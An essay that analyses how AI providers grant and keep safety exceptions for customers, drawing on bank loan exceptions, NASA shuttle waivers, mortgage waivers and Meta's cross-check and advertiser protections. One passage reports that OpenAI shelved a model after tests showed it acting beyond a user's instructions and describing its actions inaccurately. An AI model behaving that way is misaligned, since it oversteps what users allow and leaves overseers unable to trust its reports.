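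Independent review has done better in mortgage lending, where a study by Tobias Berg, cited by Brown and colleagues, found that involving risk managers reduced credit risk. Brown and colleagues point out that small-business loan officers have more discretion and may know more that is relevant to the decision. A reviewer who doesn't have that information has little to add.

AI exceptions probably fall in between. A safety reviewer can inspect a penetration tester's contracts, login controls and network limits without relying on the account manager's impression. Verifying that a customer will keep to its stated purpose is harder, particularly if the provider stores none of the customer's prompts.

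Distance between the proposer and the approver also has a drawback. Research by Liberti and Mian, which Agarwal and Ben-David cite, found that credit committees further up the hierarchy from the loan officer rely more on hard information. A safety committee that sees only a form may therefore favour large companies with certificates and compliance departments over small firms that are just as careful. Rotating staff might preserve more soft information. The Agarwal and Ben-David draft cites evidence from Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini that loan officers report more accurately when a bank rotates them. An AI provider could hand an account to a new manager before renewing an exception.

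### Separating the sale from the approval

The lending studies support giving people discretion if they know something relevant, gain nothing from saying yes and learn how earlier decisions turned out. An AI sales team may know something relevant, but it usually gains from saying yes, and serious misuse is so rare that the team can hardly learn from how its earlier decisions turned out.

To see how strong the incentive could be, suppose, again with made-up figures, that the account manager for the penetration testing firm earns a $10,000 bonus if the exception goes through and the firm signs. The chance of serious misuse is still 1 in 500 a year, and the manager would then lose a job worth $200,000 to them. The expected cost to the manager is $400 a year, so the bonus is worth 25 times as much as the risk in the first year. An honest manager may still refuse, but the pay scheme gives them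 no reason to look hard for problems.

The table compares the roles in the two lending studies with an arrangement, in the last column, that would suit safety exceptions better. Nobody has tested that arrangement at an AI company.

| Role | US bank's pilot | Swiss banks | Suggested for safety exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Loan officer | Loan officer | Account manager |
| Approves | Branch manager and loan officer together | Credit officer, for 77% of ratings | Safety reviewer outside the sales department |
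| Gains from more deals | Loan officer | Loan officer | Account manager |
| Can refuse | Branch committee | Credit officer, by lowering the rating | Safety reviewer, whom sales managers cannot overrule |

The account manager can still usefully supply facts. The Swiss officers inflated their answers to vague questions, so a request form should not ask how strong a customer's governance is. It could ask whether the customer has shown written authorisation for its last ten jobs, and require copies. The manager should not give the customer a risk score.

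The reviewer should also be able to speak to the customer's security staff without the account manager present. Otherwise the account manager controls which soft information reaches the reviewer, and the US pilot suggests that unfavourable information is the most likely to be left out.

Separating a reviewer's pay from the deal is difficult, because even a reviewer who earns no commission may own shares in the company or report to an executive with a revenue target. The shares matter little in a single decision, since one customer's contract will barely affect the share price. The reporting line matters more, because an executive who needs the sale can promote a more agreeable reviewer.

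Pressure to decide quickly can distort decisions too. The US bank based a quarter of the bonus score on speed, and average decision times fell by about three days, from roughly 40. A provider can reasonably publish a target for response times, since customers value quick answers. But a reviewer who can meet the target only by approving requests without reviewing them properly is in much the same position as a loan officer on a bonus.

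The provider would also be sensible to allow appeals against a reviewer's refusal, because reviewers make mistakes. But if appeals go to the head of sales, the reviewer can only delay the deal. A better rule would send them to a senior person with no sales target, who would have to sign a risk acceptance in their own name before overruling the reviewer.

A serious objection is that a reviewer who is blamed for every incident, and gets no credit for useful approvals, will tend to refuse too much. The penetration testers would work more slowly, and the hospital might learn of its flaw too late. Paying reviewers for good outcomes, as the Indian experiment did with loan officers, would not help much, because almost every exception passes without a known incident and careful and careless reviewers would earn about the same. A provider could instead have a second reviewer decide a sample of refusals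 and approvals from scratch, and judge the first reviewer by how well the reasons they gave hold up.

Some approvers work outside the company. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). These approvals covered access to a new model and did not relax its safeguards, but they show that an outside body can decide case by case. Officials earn no commission on a sale, but they may have other interests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, and might favour companies on good terms with the government.

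Companies can also give up revenue for safety reasons. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September after tests found that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and describe its actions inaccurately. That is encouraging, but a reviewer of exceptions rarely has evidence this strong. The tests showed a fault in the model itself, whereas an exception request usually comes from a respectable customer with no record of misuse.

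### A launch that reportedly bypassed a safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, according to several accounts, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India through Bing without waiting for the board's review.

The claim became public in June 2024 through a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted. It came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who felt that safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. The evidence was thin at that point. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had described only what "some employees believed", and that Microsoft denied the claim.

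Stronger evidence came in 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). According to an investigation by The New Yorker, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance (summarised in Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*).

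Campbell thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not think that this model posed a huge risk. People who want to skip a review can usually say that their case is harmless, and they will often be right. If a company accepts that as a reason, it will review only the cases that everyone already considers dangerous.

Microsoft was OpenAI's partner launching its own product, not a customer asking for weaker safeguards. The case is still relevant to exceptions because, if these accounts are correct, Microsoft could release the model to users without the board's approval, so the board's role seems to have been only advisory.

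An AI provider can avoid this weakness fairly easily when the exception is a software setting. It can give the safety reviewer, but nobody in sales or engineering, permission to turn off a customer's filter. The system would then also record each change, so fewer exceptions would go unrecorded. This doesn't work for lenient enforcement, where staff grant the exception by taking no action against an account.

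### Who bears the loss

The comparison with banks is weakest on who bears the harm from a mistake. The US bank in the pilot kept all its small-business loans on its own books, so each default cost it money. Its loan officers had poor incentives, but the bank had good reason to correct them and did so after about a year.

Securitisation lets lenders pass losses on by bundling loans and selling them to investors. A study by Keys and colleagues, cited in the 2013 Agarwal and Ben-David draft, found that it led to laxer screening of borrowers. In the running example, the AI provider would bear a tenth of the damage from misuse, so its position would be similar to that of a lender that has sold nine-tenths of every loan.

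The possible losses also differ in size. Applicants in the US pilot asked for about $445,000 on average, and a bank can't lose much more than it lends. The penetration testing firm brings the provider $200,000 in profit a year, but misuse through its account could do $150 million of damage, 750 times that annual profit.

Separating sales from approval therefore solves only part of the problem. It helps keep sales staff from pushing through exceptions that hurt the provider, but it doesn't prevent exceptions that benefit the provider and harm the public. In the example, even an independent reviewer acting in the provider's interest would approve the exception without any compensating controls, because the provider bears only a tenth of the expected damage. It would have to bear two-thirds before refusal became the profitable choice.

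The true share might be higher than a tenth, because a serious incident could bring new laws or frighten away other customers, and some AI companies would struggle to survive one. But a company that is short of money, or that believes a rival will take the customer anyway, may give little weight to a distant and unlikely disaster.

A provider could correct for this by instructing its reviewers to count harm to outsiders in full. In the example, they would insist on compensating controls unless the benefits to the firm and its clients already outweighed the risk. The provider would lose some sales, and outsiders would need a way to check that reviewers followed the instruction.

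Banks also find out about their mistakes sooner. By the usual statistical standards, a bank needs about 7,000 loans in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 4.2% to 5.2%. To detect a similar proportional rise in misuse, from 1 in 500 customers a year to 1 in 400, an AI provider would need to follow roughly 140,000 customers with exceptions for a year, and as many without. No provider is likely to have that many exceptions of one kind. The bank ended its pilot because of what it saw in monthly monitoring, but the same monitoring would probably not catch a bad approval policy at an AI company, so it matters more that the company gets the decision right at the start.

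## How individually reasonable exceptions add up

A provider that judges every request carefully can still take on more risk than it meant to, because nobody decides on the total. *Loan Portfolio Management* (1998), a booklet from the bank regulator OCC, told examiners that a single exception may not seem to raise a bank's risk much, but that together "even well mitigated exceptions can increase portfolio risk significantly". The OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026), a bulletin from June 2026, withdrew the booklet, but the replacement keeps those words.

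The OCC gives no figures for this claim in either booklet. It was drawing on the 1980s, when banks had focused on the quality of individual loans and still got into trouble lending to oil and gas companies, farmers and commercial property developers. But much of the claim is arithmetic, which a made-up AI provider can illustrate.

### How the number of open exceptions grows

Suppose the provider grants six new exceptions every quarter and closes 5% of those already open. It has 6 open exceptions after the first quarter and, on average, 11.7 after the second. If it grants *g* exceptions a quarter and closes a share *c* of the open ones, the number open after *t* quarters is:

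open exceptions = *g* × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*) / *c*

With these figures, about 40 exceptions are open after two years, 77 after five and 105 after ten. The total approaches *g*/*c*, or 120, because with 120 open the provider closes six a quarter, as many as it grants. If it closed 25% a quarter instead, the total would level off at 24.

The last row of the table assumes that each open exception has a 1% chance a year of leading to a serious incident, independently of the others.

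| | Closes 5% a quarter | Closes 25% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of an exception | 5 years | 1 year |
| Open after two years | 40 | 22 |
| Open in the long run | 120 | 24 |
| Chance of at least one serious incident a year, in the long run | 70% | 21% |

Both providers approve the same number of requests. To get down to 24 by refusing more, the slow one would have to cut its approvals from six a quarter to about one. Managers may still pay more attention to approvals, because each comes with a request and a signature, while an exception that nobody closes produces no paperwork.

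A single clean-up doesn't help for long either. If the slow provider cuts its open exceptions from 120 to 24 but still closes only 5% a quarter, it will have 56 open two years later.

The formula assumes that approvals stay constant, but a growing company will probably receive more requests every year. Its exceptions may then remain a steady share of its customers while their number keeps rising. The number matters more to outsiders than the share, because signing up another thousand ordinary customers does not make a hospital any safer from a misused account.

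### From many small risks to a large one

If each of 40 open exceptions carries a 1% yearly risk of a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 33% (1 − 0.99^40). Nobody knows the real risk per exception. At the 1 in 500 assumed earlier for the penetration testing firm, the yearly chance would be about 8%.

The benefits of forty exceptions add up too, so their combined risk alone isn't a reason to refuse them. If each exception is worth its risk to everyone it affects, forty independent ones are worth their combined risk on average. But a reviewer may treat a 1% risk as negligible forty times, so no one asks whether a one-in-three chance of a serious incident each year is acceptable.

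The combined risk is also likely to be higher than the recorded estimates, because reviewers are more likely to approve requests whose risk they have underestimated. Suppose that half of 100 requests carry a risk of 0.5% a year and the other half 2%. A reviewer who means to approve only the safer kind, but misjudges one in five of each, will approve 40 safer requests and 10 riskier ones. The reviewer will have recorded a risk of 0.5% a year for every approved exception, but the true average is 0.8%.

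Banks can make a similar mistake. Metropolitan Capital, a Chicago bank, failed in January 2026. Between 2018 and 2025, examiners had routinely graded the loans they sampled lower than the bank's managers did, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Failed Bank Review* (2026). The inspector general attributed the failure to a high-risk lending strategy with weak oversight, not to policy exceptions. Much of the damage also came from a single borrower. In September 2025 the regulator made the bank write off $12.6 million of one $15 million loan, which helped leave it significantly undercapitalised. A simple count of exceptions would not show this kind of concentration, because it would give a customer that sends millions of requests a day the same weight as one that sends a hundred.

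Compensating controls can fail together if they depend on the same staff. Suppose the provider promises, for each of the 40 exceptions, that an analyst will spend three hours a week reviewing the customer's flagged activity. That requires 120 hours a week, but if the analysts have only 60 to spare, they can keep the promise for only the first twenty customers. The twenty-first request looks no different from the twentieth, but once the provider approves it, at least one customer's activity will get less review than the provider promised.

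### When exceptions share a weakness

When exceptions share a weakness, incidents are rarer but much larger. Suppose all 40 customers log in through the same outside company, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that attackers break into that company. Each exception still carries a 1% risk, and the expected number of incidents is still 0.4 a year. But there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that attackers get into all 40 accounts at once. If the risks were independent, the chance of even five incidents in the same year would be only about 1 in 20,000.

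The provider would find the shared weakness harder to notice because it would most likely go many years without an incident. Reviewing the exceptions one at a time wouldn't reveal the weakness either, since each would correctly be rated a 1% risk. The OCC wrote in 1998 that such links between loans "can multiply risk many times" compared with unrelated loans.

Several exceptions for one customer can be worse than the same number spread across different customers. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time, so 1% get past both. Removing either safeguard raises this to 10%, and removing both raises it to 100%. If two customers make equally many harmful requests and have one exception each, 10% of the requests succeed overall. If one customer has both exceptions, about 50% succeed, even though the register still lists two exceptions.

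The OCC calls such combinations risk layering, and suggests that banks report how many loans they make with multiple exceptions. An AI provider could likewise report how many customers have both relaxed filters and no stored prompts, a combination available to some of Anthropic's customers. The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. But a skilled attacker might get past both anyway, in which case removing them would make less difference.

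### Why exceptions spread and outlast their reasons

Several ordinary habits lead a company to grant more exceptions or close fewer, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

Precedent increases the number of approvals. Once one law firm has an exemption from prompt storage, another can reasonably ask for the same, and the provider may find it hard to explain a refusal without revealing something about the first firm. Suppose that every twenty open exceptions lead to one additional approval a quarter. In the company that closes 5% a quarter, the additional approvals exactly cancel the closures, so the total grows by six every quarter and reaches 240 after ten years. In the company that closes 25%, the long-run total rises only from 24 to 30. Treating similar customers alike is usually a good principle, and a standing programme lets a provider do it more openly.

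Exceptions that renew automatically are seldom closed. To end one, somebody has to reopen a settled question with a customer who will probably object, and big customers have more ways to resist. Keeping the exception takes no effort. An expiry date changes this only if the provider enforces it.

The longer an exception lasts, the more likely it is that nobody remembers why the provider granted it. If a fifth of staff leave every year, there is a 4% chance that the person who requested an exception and the person who approved it will both have left after one year, and a 45% chance after five. Their successors can't easily tell whether the original reason still applies. Many will keep the exception because ending it might break something the customer depends on.

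A short record without accidents is weak evidence that exceptions are safe. In its first two years, the slow provider accumulates about 48 exception-years, where one exception-year is one exception open for one year. If each exception carries a 1% risk of a serious incident per year, there is a 62% chance that none occurs in that time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record of that length can't rule out a yearly risk of 6% per exception.

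Finally, a company may rewrite its policy to match what it already does. This can make exceptions disappear on paper, and it also moves the starting point for the next request. If the policy requires a provider to keep prompts for 30 days, a customer may get an exception for 14. Once 14 days becomes the policy, the next exception might allow seven. Each exception cuts the current period by about half, but together they cut the original period by about three quarters.

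### Waivers on the space shuttle

NASA lost two space shuttles and their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Its waivers before the Columbia accident show most of these habits.

NASA kept a list of components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. If it couldn't redesign or replace such a component, it granted a waiver and kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 items in the most critical category, of which 3,233, or 77%, had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board also criticised the waiver section of NASA's problem database, which only the most expert users could work with effectively.

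After the accident, NASA reviewed all its waivers of shuttle requirements, including those for less critical parts. Kelly reported in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005) that the review cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Thousands covered parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer applied. NASA had purged its waivers once before, after Challenger, and most of those in force in 2003 dated from then.

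This is good evidence that waivers get renewed automatically and forgotten, but the number of waivers was a poor measure of the total risk, because a waiver for a part that no longer flies adds no danger and one problem could generate hundreds of separate waivers. The paperwork did harm mainly by hiding the waivers that mattered. An independent team that studied the shuttle after an engine malfunction in 1999 had already warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made accepted risks "invisible" to managers.

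Columbia was destroyed because a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the heat protection on the left wing, a fault that was not hidden in that paperwork. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris strikes, but foam had hit it on earlier flights and it had returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had "normalized" the strikes and accepted them as no threat to the flight. NASA's problem database included only the strikes that staff had formally declared anomalies, so the others were much like unrecorded exceptions.

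In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. At the review before the next flight, managers repeated earlier assessments, including one that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. That flight went well, and nobody raised the October strike at the review for Columbia's last mission. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked up the earlier reasoning and wrote in an email that it "was lousy then and still is".

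The argument was weak even as statistics. A run of 112 flights without a disaster couldn't rule out a 1 in 38 chance of disaster on each flight, because at that level of risk such a run would still happen about 5% of the time.

Past success also shifted the burden of proof. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, and managers refused. The board concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. A long-standing exception can shift the burden in the same way at an AI provider if the person who wants to end it has to show that the customer is dangerous and the provider keeps none of the customer's prompts.

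### Normalisation of deviance and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to explain the Challenger accident, in which rubber seals in the booster rockets failed on a cold morning. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, although the design did not permit any such damage. In Vaughan's account, engineers analysed the damage each time and accepted it because they judged that enough margin remained. They then compared the next case with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. They followed NASA's rules and believed they were acting safely.

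The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that a NASA manager had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for one flight after another. The most senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. At least those engineers had not come to see the danger as normal. Ham's email about Columbia also suggests that people can recognise a bad argument and still let a decision stand. Vaughan did consider pressure, but mainly as something that had shaped what engineers and managers thought was reasonable.

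This disagreement affects which remedy will work. If people sincerely lose sight of the original standard, showing them the trend and reminding them of the standard should help. If they have doubts but lack the power to act, somebody independent needs the authority to refuse. The Columbia board saw signs of both. It criticised NASA's failure to analyse trends, and it found that safety staff had "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". Board member Stephen Turcotte told Flight International that the "programme should not be deciding its own margins", and the board recommended an independent authority over requirements and waivers.

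Another objection is that investigators study organisations that had disasters and pay much less attention to those that tolerated similar faults without one. We therefore can't infer from two accidents how often gradual acceptance ends in disaster.

This process can also be hard to distinguish from learning. A part that survives more wear than its designers expected may be stronger than they thought. AI providers face the same difficulty, since a year without trouble does count slightly in a customer's favour. Providers can limit self-deception by writing down, when they grant an exception, what would count as a warning sign. Otherwise they can easily interpret every later event as reassuring.

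Vaughan's account convincingly describes how standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them, but it is much less useful for predicting which exceptions will end in disaster.

### Loans waived into mortgage pools

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment banks bought large numbers of mortgages to pool and sell to investors. They hired outside firms to check the loans against underwriting guidelines before buying them. A bank could still accept a loan that failed the check, which the industry called waiving it in.

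Clayton Holdings was the largest of these firms, its former president told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Clayton gave the commission data on loans it had inspected in 2006 and the first half of 2007, HuffPost reported. The commission found that banks had used waivers to accept many loans that failed Clayton's checks. Clayton complained that analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

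A loan approved by waiver is not necessarily a bad loan. It might have failed review because a document was missing, or because the borrower's debts exceeded the limit even though they had large savings. A better test than counting these loans would be to compare their default rate with that of similar loans that passed review.

The mortgage case is most useful as an example of a shared weakness. While house prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't keep up with payments could usually sell the house or refinance. When prices fell across the country, large numbers of borrowers lost these options at about the same time. A reviewer checking one loan file could not have seen how many other loans also depended on rising prices.

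We can learn much less from the case about renewal or lost memory, because a bank accepts a loan by waiver only once. An AI provider can withdraw most exceptions later, which is an advantage over a bank that has already bought a bad loan, provided the provider does withdraw them. Like an AI provider, the investment banks passed on much of the risk, but their investors had at least agreed to buy something risky, even if the sellers told them too little about it.

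### How loan exceptions rise and fall

Reports from US bank supervisors suggest that loan exceptions increase in good times and decrease after losses.

In July 2005, Barbara Grunkemeyer, an official at the OCC, a US bank regulator, warned that banks needed to control and monitor exceptions carefully. She also wanted managers to answer for the quality of loans as well as their volume (Insurance Journal, 2005). That year, another regulator told Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that collapsed in 2008, that its underwriting exceptions showed a "lack of compliance with bank policy". According to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the regulator found problems year after year and told the bank to correct them, but did not force it to change.

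Smaller banks had similar problems. Division presidents had authority over lending at a Georgia bank whose failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $336.1 million. A government review found that compliance with loan policy "was not effectively monitored", Trubey reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

The OCC (2010) reported that examiners saw fewer approved exceptions after the crisis. By 2014 exceptions were increasing again, mainly in commercial lending. The OCC (2014) compared the general easing of standards to that of 2004 to 2006. It warned that more exceptions on top of looser standards can add risk that "only surfaces during times of stress".

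The OCC's *2016 Survey of Credit Underwriting Practices*, the last in its series, covered 93 banks. It reported that approved exceptions had risen over the year from 20% to 22% for commercial products and from 5% to 11% for retail products, though the OCC did not specify what these were percentages of. Examiners judged the reasons for commercial exceptions satisfactory at 42% of the banks that tracked such exceptions, down from 51% a year earlier. About 98% of banks with commercial products tracked exceptions, so tracking alone evidently didn't stop the deterioration.

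The easing of the mid-2010s did not end in a crisis like the one in 2008, so a rise in exceptions is not a reliable warning by itself. Competition and economic growth also loosened the standards themselves, which makes it hard to tell how much harm, if any, came from the exceptions.

Banks at least suffer losses in a recession every so often and remember why they had the rules. An AI provider has no comparable cycle, so its exceptions could accumulate for much longer before it has to reconsider them.

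## Why important customers get more exceptions and keep them longer

A company that is afraid of losing a customer finds it harder to refuse or end an exception. AI providers publish too little to show how often this happens. Microsoft turns off filters only for managed customers and members of certain programmes, and the Pentagon tried to force its terms on Anthropic. Neither case shows how a provider weighs a customer's revenue against the risk.

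Better evidence comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the bank Credit Suisse, because journalists, regulators and lawyers have examined internal documents from both. These cases can show how customer power works, but not how common it is.

### Meta's cross-check lists

Meta normally removes a post as soon as its software or staff decide that it breaks the rules. Since 2013, under a system it calls cross-check, Meta has given posts from selected accounts extra review before deciding whether to remove them.

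In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, about the company's programme for an elite tier of users. The programme included nearly 5.8 million users in 2020 (Marcus, 2021, *Facebook created secret elite tier of users*). A 2019 internal review had called the practice "not publicly defensible". Facebook replied that much of the material was out of date, and that it had found the problems itself and was working on them.

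The lists grew partly because adding a name was easy. Until September 2020, most employees could do it, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. In October 2021 the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, though this figure may not be comparable to the earlier one. They included politicians, journalists and dissidents, whose posts Meta did not want to delete by mistake, and high-value advertisers, whom Meta listed partly "to protect revenue".

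Meta does need some way to catch its mistakes. It was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors a day. These figures come from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022. The board is a panel of outside experts that Meta funds through an independent trust.

When Meta flags a post from a listed account, up to four more reviews follow:

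1. A regional team that knows the language and local context looks at the post.
2. If that team thinks the post breaks the rules, the Early Response Team reviews it. This team can apply exceptions to the rules, and it is the first that can order the post's removal.
3. In difficult cases, the Early Response Team consults policy, legal and communications staff.
4. In rare cases, senior executives decide.

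The post stays up during review, and the process ends as soon as any reviewer clears it. Suppose each reviewer gets one post in ten wrong, independently of the others. With two reviews, Meta would remove only 1% of harmless posts, because both reviewers would have to be wrong. But 19% of rule-breaking posts would stay up, and with four reviews 34% would. Meta told the board it preferred to err towards leaving these accounts' posts up because of "the perception of censorship".

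The reviews were also slow. Meta aimed to complete the regional review within 12 to 120 hours, but a final decision took more than five days on average. For posts from the United States, the average was about 12 days, and one post waited 222 days. Meta acknowledged that people mostly view a post soon after it goes up, so even a correct decision often came too late to prevent most of the harm. Meta said the posts that waited longest were the less serious ones.

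In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and people viewed them 56 million times before Meta removed them more than a day later. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only took down the posts. It later signed a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook, though the Oversight Board did not show that the two decisions were connected.

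Meta's shortage of reviewers helped listed users and hurt everyone else. Its algorithm also picks out posts from ordinary accounts for a second look, but reviewers must deal with listed accounts first. A listed user's post stays up until someone reviews it, while an ordinary user's post gets the original penalty if nobody reviews it within two to four days. In early 2022, reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the algorithm's picks they examined, so many of the posts Meta removed without a second look were probably harmless.

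The Oversight Board concluded that Meta's cross-check programme served business concerns more directly than the human rights aims Meta gave for it. Businesses could qualify by bringing in a certain amount of spending or revenue. Meta gave its highest sensitivity rating to accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 42% of the content that went through list-based review. Meta earned about 12 times as much per person there as in Asia-Pacific. Other causes, such as a larger number of news organisations, may explain part of the two countries' high share of reviewed content, but Meta refused to tell the board who was on the lists, citing privacy law.

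Meta could not show that the extra reviews made its decisions more accurate. It measured how often reviewers cleared a flagged post, and for listed accounts this ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. A high figure could mean that the software had flagged harmless posts, or that reviewers were too lenient with important accounts. Someone would have to check a sample of the final decisions to find out which, and Meta gave the board no sign that it did so.

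Some accounts had a stronger protection, which Meta calls a technical correction. It automatically blocks enforcement of one rule against one account, and Meta was applying about a thousand a day. Different teams had sometimes given the same account different corrections. Meta admitted that together these had shielded some accounts from a wide variety of enforcement actions, although nobody had decided to give those accounts such broad protection.

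### What Meta changed

The board made 32 non-binding recommendations. In March 2023 Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, rejected five and said it would study one. The table lists some of those most relevant to customer power.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Stop running cross-check with a backlog | Accepted |
| Do not leave severe violations up during review | Accepted; Meta said it already removed the most extreme content |
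| Keep business considerations out of decisions that affect human rights | Accepted in part; Meta said such considerations are inherent in a company |
| Require employees from two teams to approve each new listing | Accepted in part; Meta preferred audits and quality checks, because extra approvers would be costly |
| Set clear criteria for removal from the list, including repeated violations | Accepted in part; violations can bring an audit forward but are not enough on their own |
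| Publicly mark politicians and business partners who are listed | Rejected; Meta feared that attackers would target them |
| Publish how many people saw harmful posts because of the delay | Rejected |

By October 2023, Meta had cleared its review backlog and more than halved the list of users exempt from particular rules, according to The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* (2023). For 90% of review jobs, the time to a decision fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, enough to turn a five-day wait into about five hours. The remaining 10% could still include some of the most prominent cases.

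Meta made less progress on who gets protection and how that protection harms other people. In late 2024 it began expanding cross-check and moved its regional teams to reviewing posts, which left them no time to look regularly for accounts that deserved listing. Meta had also committed to using independent specialists to decide who belongs on the lists and to searching for unintended blocks on enforcement, but it downgraded both commitments to "assessing feasibility."

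*H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes Meta's request to the board in March 2025 for advice on how to extend cross-check to more users. By the end of that year, Meta had let regional staff nominate accounts before elections and similar events, and had moved the commitment on specialists back to partial implementation. It had also built systems to measure mistakes, but was still validating the figures and had not published any. Three years after the board's opinion, outsiders still could not tell whether listed accounts got more accurate decisions or just more lenient ones.

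### Advertisers that Meta did not want to lose

Cross-check mostly covers ordinary posts, which earn Meta money indirectly. The conflict is sharper in advertising, because Meta earns money directly from ads that break its rules. Reuters obtained internal documents about this, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories Reuters published from them in late 2025.

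Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some bigger spenders, known as High Value Accounts, could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. These counts overstate the difference in treatment, because an advertiser that runs more advertisements will collect more strikes. For example, eight strikes on 100 advertisements is a rate of 8%, while 500 strikes on 100,000 is 0.5%.

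That defence fails for Beijing Tengze Technology, which was on an internal list of Meta's top 200 advertisers. Meta found that more than half of Tengze's advertisements broke its rules against deceptive practices, but kept Tengze as a customer and charged it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Tengze, but did not say when.

The higher charge was part of a general policy. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suspects below that level had to pay more to win auctions for ad space. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly.

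These "penalty bids" therefore probably did some good, but they also made each remaining scam advertisement more profitable for Meta. If the policy reduced the number of scam advertisements by 20% and raised their average price by 15%, Meta would lose only 8% of its revenue from them, whereas a ban would eliminate all of it. An AI provider that charged extra for reduced safeguards would likewise have a financial reason to keep them reduced.

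Meta also capped the revenue it would lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, according to a document from February, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from harmless advertisements that the team blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. By another internal estimate, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements that carried higher legal risk, so the team could have removed advertisements worth less than 4% of that revenue.

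Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had written to staff that "We have specific revenue guardrails", and employees who read that would probably have treated the figure as a hard limit.

Meta's advertising agencies in China are the clearest example of a protected group. China bans Facebook, but Chinese companies can still advertise on it to people abroad, and Meta makes most of these sales through 11 large agencies. When Meta's software flags an advertisement from one of these agencies, the advertisement keeps running until a person reviews it. If staff are busy, the review can take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives".

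The agencies could also share their protected accounts with smaller agencies, which sold access to advertisers Meta had never dealt with. One official partner promised customers an "80% lower chance of suspension". A Reuters reporter told resellers that he wanted to run banned ads. He got accounts for $30 or less each, and his ads promoting unrealistic investment returns ran without interruption.

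According to the documents, the fraud usually came from small and medium-sized businesses that the agencies had recruited, and Meta's two largest advertisers, the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, were not the source. Meta gave the protection to important partners, but much of the benefit went to customers it might otherwise have blocked.

In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 accounts that had spent $28 million on rule-breaking advertisements in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. That does not prove the protections caused the violations, because agencies handled most of Meta's Chinese sales anyway.

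When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which were responsible for $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that colleagues working on advertising growth did not object. Meta's spokesman said the figures were not final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

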